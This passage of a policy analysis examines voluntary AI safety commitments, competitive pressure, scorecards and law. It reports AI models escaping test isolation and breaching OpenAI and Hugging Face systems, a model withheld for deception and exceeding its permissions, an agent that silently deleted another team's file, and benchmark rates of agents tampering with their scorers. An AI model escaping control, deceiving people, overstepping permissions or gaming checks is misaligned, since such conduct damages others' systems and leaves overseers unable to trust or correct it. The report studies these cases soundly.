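OpenAI had prepared for the same problem ten months earlier, in its April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

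Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The third condition is part of the difficulty. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If, to use invented numbers, a rival's unprotected model created a 5% chance of such harm, and releasing a second model with weaker safeguards would raise it to 5.2%, OpenAI could reasonably call the increase small. But a third developer could say the same about an increase from 5.2% to 5.4%, and each release would make the next one look less important.

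The fourth condition limits this slide but doesn't stop it, because OpenAI would only have to stay safer than the rival that prompted the change, which may not take much if that rival is careless. The public announcement may limit it more, because customers and governments would learn exactly when OpenAI had lowered its standards and which competitor it blamed.

### What one company's restraint can achieve

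Critics see both policies as evidence that safety promises weaken under competition. The companies reply that holding back alone may achieve little. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that one company could slow development without regulation.

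Whether a pause by one developer reduces risk depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose one careful developer adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe and three rivals add 1 point each, for a total of 3.5. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3. But its customers, investors and researchers may move to the rivals and help them advance faster. If that raises each rival's contribution to 1.2 points, the total becomes 3.6, slightly higher than without the pause. In this example, the pause lowers the total only if each rival's contribution rises by less than about 0.17 points.

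Nobody knows which side of that point the real industry is on. If a company with many close competitors paused briefly, few customers might switch, so the pause might do little harm, but it might also prevent little harm. The calculation also omits what governments could learn from a pause. If a leading developer stopped work because it could not make a model safe, that would be stronger evidence of danger than any published warning.

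Anthropic's reply is in some tension with its account of its own record. The company credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months, which would mean that it influenced others by acting alone. METR, which introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, may have influenced all three companies. Competitors that copy a company's promises may also copy its exceptions.

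The companies' reply is most convincing as an argument for rules that bind all developers at once. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for collective action among developers, combined with government measures, so that safety keeps pace with models' capabilities. Voluntary promises that depend on competitors' behaviour cannot secure this, because each company can cite another's conduct as a reason not to act.

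### Safeguards that a threshold may have triggered

Anthropic says that its own framework changed what it did by giving it an incentive to develop classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company built increasingly accurate classifiers to meet the framework's AI Safety Level 3 standard, which it activated in May 2025.

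That is the company's judgement of its own policy, and it had other reasons to build classifiers. For example, a weapon made with Claude's help would have ruined Anthropic's reputation. Some other developers built similar classifiers, which suggests that Anthropic might have done so without this policy, though those developers may have been following their own frameworks.

The policy is more likely to have affected when Anthropic applied the safeguards. The company's tests could not show whether its models were dangerous, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Without a written threshold, it could more easily have waited for proof. It had tried to get better evidence from a laboratory trial, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

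Anthropic also says the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. So the clearest claimed success involves a measure the company could afford, while the promise it withdrew nine months later could have been extremely expensive to keep. Responsible Care's members also improved most where it served their own interests.

### Astra and the breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI faced a more expensive test in the summer of 2026. Its framework requires strong safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, even during development. On 7 August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its forthcoming Astra model and was pausing work and slowing the model's development.

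OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had crossed the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never given a model this rating before.

A working framework would produce this sequence of events, but a security incident in July could also have produced much of it. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and Astra's possible rating as evidence of growing risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after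 security incident* reports that OpenAI had paused some training and evaluation.

The new precautions required substantial computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says monitoring takes about 20% extra computing. If that means 20 additional units for every 100 that a model uses, a company with a fixed supply of computing power could do about 17% less with it (1 − 1/1.2). OpenAI would be unlikely to accept such a loss just for appearances.

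OpenAI would probably have tightened its monitoring after its models broke into another company's systems even without a framework, because it had lawsuits, customers and its own security to think about. The framework more plausibly explains why OpenAI assessed Astra against a published threshold, told the public the result, and applied safeguards before release. A developer that had a similar breach but no framework would be a useful comparison, but there isn't one.

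Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was rewriting its rules while applying them. The company was also pausing frontier reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it for success. The rewrite could use what OpenAI learned from the breach to make requirements stricter, or it could make the next Critical model easier to release. Only the wording of the new thresholds would show which.

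### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks it had permission to do.

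Of all the cases, this looks most like a company keeping its Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. But OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it had never published a safety promise, because the faults would have bothered customers directly. A business that lets a model handle its email or code does not want one that deceives it or exceeds its permissions.

The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed may have been an internal one that outsiders could not have held OpenAI to. In METR's comparison, the 2025 version of OpenAI's published framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, but has no separate category for deception. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Reuters story, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of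 reinforcement learning. It also said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public waited weeks rather than years for a better model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Internal records could show how much the public framework contributed. If the product team wanted to launch the earlier model and the safety team used a written rule to stop it, that would be strong evidence that the framework changed the outcome. If everyone agreed that the earlier model was a poor product, the framework probably made no difference.

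### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research, including research on AI. Version 3.0 sets it at a model that could produce two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. Faster progress could make every other danger arrive sooner, so Anthropic lists its most ambitious safeguards for this threshold. For example, it plans to keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work and to attempt new kinds of security against the best-resourced attackers.

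On 5 November 2026, METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the pace. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an investor filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

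METR's estimate of a doubling does not by itself show that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold of two years of progress in one year. METR compared the pace with a more recent period than the policy does, and it measured only well-specified tasks. Anthropic had to make a judgement, as it had with biological weapons, and it again chose the more cautious answer.

The order of events suggests that outside scrutiny influenced the declaration, though Anthropic may have been preparing it already. The company also had a legal reason to be candid, because it can be liable for misleading investors. But the policy at least gave outsiders something specific to dispute, since without it there would have been no threshold to declare and no August report for METR to criticise.

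It is less clear that the declaration changed how Anthropic builds its models. The company had planned the safeguards before it declared the threshold met, and version 3.0 describes many of them as goals it may revise. Anthropic promises to delay only if no competitor is close or if all competitors can show that their models are safe. Outside review would become compulsory for a heavily redacted risk report, but METR had already reviewed the August report. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the November assessment, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

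## Pressure from business customers, employees, investors and public scorecards

Outside criticism, such as METR's of Anthropic's August risk report, harms a company only if people the company depends on act on it. In the consumer argument, those people are ordinary customers. Business customers, employees and investors could also act, and one large contract or senior researcher matters far more to an AI developer than one subscriber. The best evidence that reputation can change companies' conduct without pressure from consumers comes from workplace safety and industrial pollution.

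### What one press release did

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces each year. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and the trade press. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity.

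A plant fined $39,500 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $40,500, but OSHA issues a press release only about the second. If workplaces near plants just above the press-release cutoff later improve more than those near plants just below it, publicity is the likely reason. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity, works well here because OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so companies had no reason to push for a penalty just below it.

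After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. They also had fewer serious accidents, so the improvement went beyond pleasing inspectors. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. The neighbouring workplaces therefore improved more than they would have if they had been inspected themselves, and a single press release reached many of them.

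Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. That number depends heavily on the method. Johnson (2017), a draft of the same paper, put it at "at least 40", which would still be a large effect for one press release.

Neighbouring workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in unions in each county and by whether the state had a right-to-work law, which weakens unions. The most likely explanation, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage and unions help them use it. It is less likely that managers made improvements because the news reminded them of OSHA's penalties, since that reminder should have worked where unions were weak too.

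### Pollution figures and share prices

Investors reacted when the US government first published the Toxics Release Inventory in 1989. This is the public record of chemical releases that researchers later used to judge Responsible Care. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the reaction by estimating abnormal returns:

*abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement*

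On the day the figures came out, the companies in the inventory lost an average of 4.1 million dollars in stock market value, relative to how their shares normally move with the market. For example, if shares in a company worth 1 billion dollars normally move in line with the market, but fall by 0.1% on a day the market rises by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −0.6%, a loss of 6 million dollars. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures.

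*Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) followed the companies after that day and found that those whose shares fell the most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. Investors may have pushed them to clean up, but they may instead have cut more because they had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate, or the angriest neighbours. When Bui set out to test whether disclosure had caused the cuts, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, the existing research was mainly stock-market studies.

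Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how thousands of plants responded when the government added more chemicals to the inventory. Plants owned by privately held firms improved faster, which is hard to explain by investor pressure because those firms have no public share price to protect. Plants close to their company's headquarters also improved faster, perhaps because executives care what their neighbours think.

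Large firms in the same study reduced their total emissions without significantly reducing the most harmful ones. A company judged by its total emissions can improve that figure by cutting the chemical it releases the most of by weight, even if another is far more dangerous.

Both programmes publicised facts that companies would probably have preferred to keep quiet. OSHA's inspectors had found the violations, and the law made plants report their emissions. In a voluntary commitment, the company chooses what to say about itself. These studies therefore support inspecting companies and publishing the results. They support voluntary commitments only to the extent that the commitments give outsiders something to inspect.

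### Business customers

A business that lets an AI agent work on its files has a direct interest in how the agent behaves. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Suppose a business gives agents 10,000 tasks a month, and one in every hundred cases of cheating costs it $1,000. An agent that cheats on 1% of tasks would cost the business $1,000 a month, and one that cheats on 50% would cost it $50,000. Out of self-interest alone, the business should be willing to pay up to $49,000 a month more for the agent that cheats less. Unlike a household, it may also have staff whose job is to compare suppliers.

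Those staff have much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, because nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the business. Business customers are therefore likely to reward reliability and data security, but to reward protection against catastrophe only when it comes from the same work. For example, training agents not to deceive customers may also make them less likely to escape the developer's control, but storing model weights more securely does little for the customer's own work.

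Most contracts are private, so outsiders cannot easily see whether businesses choose suppliers this way. Information about safety is at least reaching businesses. The trade publication eWEEK wrote in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that low grades on a public safety scorecard raised "fresh questions about vendor governance and safety controls", but it also warned readers that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

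Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December meant to help users and decision-makers choose a model. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. An index this new can't yet have much effect on contracts. In a year, researchers could compare changes in spending on models with good and bad scores, if they accounted for price and ability.

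In the most visible case of a large customer responding to a safety promise, the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for keeping its promise. Few businesses have the government's power to do that, but any customer can prefer a supplier with fewer restrictions.

### Employees

AI developers depend on a small number of highly skilled researchers, who can easily find other work. If enough of them refuse to work for a careless company, it will fall behind. Suppose replacing a researcher costs $5 million in pay and lost time. Keeping a promise that costs $300 million would then be worthwhile if it prevented 60 resignations, and keeping one that costs $30 million would be worthwhile if it prevented six.

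On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon argued that their safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Coxon didn't call the safety work fake.

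Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar warning, had drawn about 6 million views. The replies may explain the difference. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence.

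Anthropic said in an official statement that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, while OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. In a CNN interview, Dario Amodei then agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. A day earlier, he had published an essay that called for pacing AI development and invited outside evaluators to watch. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had said the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' abilities. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

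The resignation clearly drew attention to the danger, but its effect on what Anthropic and OpenAI did is much less certain. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators by the end of September. But Amodei's essay came only four days after the resignation, which is little time to design a programme of outside evaluation, so Anthropic had probably planned some of it already. The July breach at Hugging Face had also given both companies a strong reason to invite scrutiny.

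David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued for more departures in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

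Whether leaving helps depends on who leaves and who replaces them. A company may slow down a little if it loses a researcher who makes its models more capable, but it may become less careful if it loses someone who writes its safety reports or argues against risky launches. Suppose 20 of a developer's 100 senior staff would object to a dangerous release. If 15 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, the share of objectors falls from 20% to 5%.

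Threatening to leave can therefore be more useful than leaving, as long as staff act together and the company believes them. OpenAI's employees publicly questioned its Pentagon agreement without resigning en masse, and the company amended the agreement within days, though customers were also angry. In Johnson's study, bad publicity improved safety only where workers could use it to bargain, which suggests why acting together matters. Those workers, though, were demanding protection for themselves, whereas AI researchers would have to bargain mainly on behalf of the public.

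### Investors

Investors have a financial reason to care about safety if a failure would lead to lawsuits, lost customers or a shutdown ordered by the government. But they can lose only what they invested, and a catastrophe could do far more damage than that. An investor who sees a small chance of losing the whole investment and a large chance of a high return may want the company to go faster.

Anthropic made one of its most important safety statements to investors. It declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research in an amended S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The statement is more credible than a similar claim in a blog post because misleading investors carries legal risk.

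Evidence that a model speeds up AI research can alarm safety researchers but please shareholders, because it also suggests that the company will soon have better products to sell. High pollution figures, by contrast, were bad news for investors because they pointed to waste, lawsuits and stricter regulation. A filing may therefore make an AI company more candid about risk without giving it any reason to reduce that risk.

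The stock-market studies of pollution would also be hard to repeat for AI. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so even a serious finding about one of their models might barely move the share price. A company whose whole business is AI would be a better test once its shares traded publicly.

### How the scorecards work

A scorecard can help all three groups compare companies by summarizing long documents and technical tests. The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers on 37 indicators in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public documents, test results and companies' survey answers until 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

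| Area | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall grade | 37 | C+ | C | C |

Meta came fourth, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Existential safety, which covers how a company would keep control of far more capable systems, was the industry's weakest area.

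The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It covers models rather than companies, and relies on the models' behaviour rather than their developers' documents. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. It tests each model in 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The table compares some of the results with the Future of Life Institute's overall grades for the developers.

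| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Developer's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | C |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% | C+ |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | F |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | C |

Small differences in score mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. The large gaps are more reliable. Two of Google's models are nearly 55 percentage points apart, so a grade for a whole company is a poor guide to any one product.

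According to the tracker, a single attempt to make GPT-6.2 Astra help with a biological weapon succeeds 2.9% of the time. A buyer who saw only that figure could easily overestimate the protection. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.971⁵⁰), though real attempts aren't independent and a developer may ban a user who keeps trying.

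### Do the grades reward paperwork?

A common objection to scorecards is that they reward companies for writing about safety. In the institute's index, information sharing, safety frameworks and governance account for 18 of the 37 indicators. The institute says companies could improve their scores with "relatively modest effort", and it advises four of the nine developers to publish a full safety framework, which they could do without changing their models.

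Anthropic's grades average 2.55 points across the six domains, OpenAI's 2.10 and Google DeepMind's 1.95, on the usual scale where a B− is 2.7 and a C+ is 2.3. Without the three domains that depend most on documents and governance, the averages fall to 2.10, 1.87 and 1.77. The order stays the same, but Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from 0.60 points to 0.33. This rough calculation suggests that almost half of the lead comes from how Anthropic describes and governs its work.

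The remaining areas also rely partly on what companies publish, so the true share could be higher. But the experts also considered how companies behaved. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but said the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking. The institute calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for what companies do.

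Gray Swan's results also suggest that companies' written policies bear some relation to how their models behave. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest grades in July, and the seven models that cheated least in December all came from those two companies. But the policies may not have caused the good behaviour, because wealthy developers with large safety teams may be better at both writing policies and training models. The ranking also depends on the test. On another test, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read.

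Behavioural tests don't show whether a thief could steal the model's weights or whether a chief executive can overrule the safety team. Companies can also train for a published test, much as large firms seem to have done with the pollution figures. Keeping the questions private makes this harder.

The testers may have conflicts of interest too. Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers. The rules allow an evaluator to have recently worked for the company being tested, or to be waiting for a job offer from it. They also can't stop a company from inviting back only the evaluators who evaluated it favourably. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*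 (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's opening to outside evaluators will lead to meaningful oversight.

### Have companies changed anything in response?

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition of its index. This is the clearest response to the index, and it is a small one. The companies gave outsiders new information, but answering questions about safety doesn't make a model safer.

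Meta's rise from sixth to fourth place in July 2026 looks more promising. The company had published a more detailed safety framework and was offering rewards for finding flaws related to catastrophic risks. But approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe could explain the new framework equally well. Meta also rose in the ranking even though, over the same period, it was one of four leading developers that weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

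The other three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which nevertheless took the top three places. The experts criticised the retreat, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. A company that leads the ranking has little to gain from following that advice, since journalists and customers mostly notice who came first. Improvements can also be temporary. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers became more transparent about their models in 2024 but less transparent in 2025.

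The broadest evidence is about individual warnings rather than grades. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluations of AI models that governments, academics and testing organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identifies 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as changing the model or adding a safeguard.

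Companies may have fixed some of those problems quietly or without crediting the people who found them. The remaining 25 findings, 14% of the total, are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often outside testing works. They show that companies sometimes act on specific, embarrassing facts. OSHA's press releases may have worked better because inspectors could return and impose another penalty. The Belfer Center's researchers recommend similar powers for AI, including formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone else to verify the fixes.

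## How voluntary commitments interact with law

Only a law could give outside evaluators of AI powers like those of OSHA's inspectors, and voluntary commitments may make such a law less likely. Companies can use voluntary measures to weaken demand for stricter rules, a tactic known as pre-emption by self-regulation. But a commitment can also become a legal duty if a prosecutor treats breaking it as deception or a legislature writes it into a statute.

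### Why a company might act before the law does

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, note that people who want a new law have to organise, lobby and campaign for it. A company can therefore head them off by voluntarily giving them enough of what they want that the rest isn't worth the effort.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict pollution law would be worth 100 million dollars to the public and that winning it would cost 40 million, for a net gain of 60 million. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 65 million, the law would add only 35 million, less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners give up. The public gains 65 million instead of 60 million, and the companies also benefit because they avoid the strictest rules.

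That good result depends on the companies doing what they promised. If the measures turn out to be worth only 20 million and the public can't tell, the public has given up a campaign that would have left it 40 million better off. Safety work at an AI company is a credence attribute, so the public could easily make this mistake.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company and activists, with or without an active regulator. Without an active regulator, the company regulates itself to prevent or end a boycott, which helps the activists and hurts the company. With an active regulator, the company regulates itself to keep the regulator from acting, which helps the company and hurts the activists. Egorov and Harstad add in the working paper that when the regulator is active, activists start and continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely.

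In their model, self-regulation also saves administrative costs but causes delay. Both sides might wait, the regulator because it expects the company to act soon, and the company to see whether the pressure fades.

Governments may have their own reasons to accept weak promises. Papyshev and Chan's *Fugazi regulation for AI* argues that vague, unenforceable principles are justifiable when a government struggles to tell harmless uses of a technology from harmful ones. A strict rule could then block many of the harmless uses too.

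### Getting every company to join

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies reduces support for regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. The researchers asked people about strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a possible voluntary programme and asked again. The programme was either shallow, with 30% recycled content in the packaging, or deep, with 70%, and either half or all of the companies in the industry took part.

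Relatively modest programmes reduced all three groups' demand for strict rules. Malhotra (2019) gives the results of simulations based on the experiments:

| What companies do | How often supporters of strict rules prevail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| All join a shallow programme | 16% |
| All join a deep programme | 4% |

A shallow programme that every company joins therefore provides about four-fifths of the protection from regulation that a deep one does (52 percentage points compared with 64), presumably for much less money. Programmes that only some companies joined had far less effect. Malhotra and colleagues wrote in their 2017 working paper that people responded "only when nearly all companies" took part, but wrote more cautiously in the published abstract that the effects were strongest when all companies did.

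With its sixteen signatories and loose wording, the White House pledge on AI looks a lot like the broad, shallow kind.

But the effect may be much smaller than the simulations suggest. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with over 2,800 Americans, using real company pledges and real proposed laws. In the first, telling people about Coca-Cola's promises on plastic waste had no significant effect on their support for a bottle-deposit law. Learning about the promises improved their opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but did not make Coca-Cola any better at persuading them to support or oppose the law.

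Kim and colleagues' second experiment was about insecticides that harm bees, an issue on which people were less likely to have fixed views. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when people read about Walmart's efforts to reduce these chemicals. They were more likely to think the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support for a law. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support. These two reactions largely offset each other.

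Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample, and a fall of less than two points among people who passed a check on whether they had absorbed the information. The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to, because a small average shift can decide a close political contest. But a fall that small is weak evidence that companies can talk the public out of wanting a law.

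The credibility of a commitment seems to matter too. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland, which was holding a referendum on whether to regulate Swiss companies' conduct in other countries. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Hearing about self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially. A company that wants to hold off a law may therefore have to accept some real constraint.

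### When a pledge makes a law more popular

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that company announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. Their two studies covered practices such as selling cage-free eggs and managing forests sustainably. An announcement might lead people to think that no law is needed, or that the issue is serious enough to require one. Kim and colleagues, apparently describing the same work, call the increase in support moderate and say it was clearest among conservatives.

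This may not contradict the findings of Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programme. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make every company do what some had already chosen to do. The same pledge could make it easier to pass a law that copies it and harder to pass one that goes further.

California's recent history fits that pattern. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a demanding AI safety bill. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as many had already promised to do in Seoul. According to the law firm Kilpatrick (2025), the 2024 proposals included mandatory outside audits and a "kill switch", while SB 53 concentrates on transparency. The pledges may have made the milder law look reasonable, but companies also lobbied hard against the stricter one, and nobody can separate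 the two influences.

### What people want for AI

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they don't want to leave AI safety to the companies. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), published weeks after the first White House pledge, reported that 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Three years later, after several more pledges, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

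The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned both polls, favours stronger AI rules, and the wording of its questions may have increased support for them. In one 2026 question, the option of mandatory standards mentioned preventing biological weapons, while the option of no regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The 1,007 likely voters came from online panels that people choose to join. Support for oversight varied with the wording, but all eight versions of the question produced a majority, from 59% to 78%. Support was weaker among voters aged 18 to 34, only half of whom preferred required review.

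A less direct method produces much smaller differences. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants saw pairs of invented policies and chose one from each pair. The policies varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

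People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it put safety first, but only about three points more likely if it put governments in charge. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People had no clear preference about who should regulate AI in the workplace.

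The result was 43 points in one survey and three in the other partly because the surveys covered different countries and partly because they used different methods. People asked only about required and voluntary review will think about that difference, while people comparing whole policies may care more about a policy's purpose than about who runs it. Voters who say they want binding rules might therefore accept a voluntary scheme if they believed it would keep them safe.

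In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of American adults thought AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, only 9% thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, and 33% were unsure. If the Swiss finding about credibility applies here, AI pledges should do little to reduce public demand for laws.

Researchers could test whether AI companies' pledges reduce public support for regulation by telling some people about the pledges and comparing their support with everyone else's. No published experiment seems to have done this directly. If 65% of people support required review, the experiment would need about 4,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall. It would also miss any effect on legislators, who hear from companies more often than voters do. Polls showing support for required review can't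 answer the question, because that support might have been even higher without the pledges.

### When a broken promise is a deception

Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences if it misleads customers. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

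If an AI company advertises that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, then skips the test for one model and keeps the advertisement, there is a strong case that it misled customers. The case is weak if the company claimed only to "take safety seriously". The company is also in a better position if it openly withdraws its promise before skipping the test, since customers can no longer say it misled them about the new model.

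Deception law covers only material claims, meaning those likely to affect consumers' choices, so it depends on some of the same facts as the consumer argument. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but companies can dispute this. A developer accused of breaking a promise about biological weapons could point out that hardly any customers had heard of the promise, let alone chosen a product because of it. Deception law is therefore strongest on subjects customers already care about, such as privacy or their children's safety.

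Penalties can also take a long time. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It obtains an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. State attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away.

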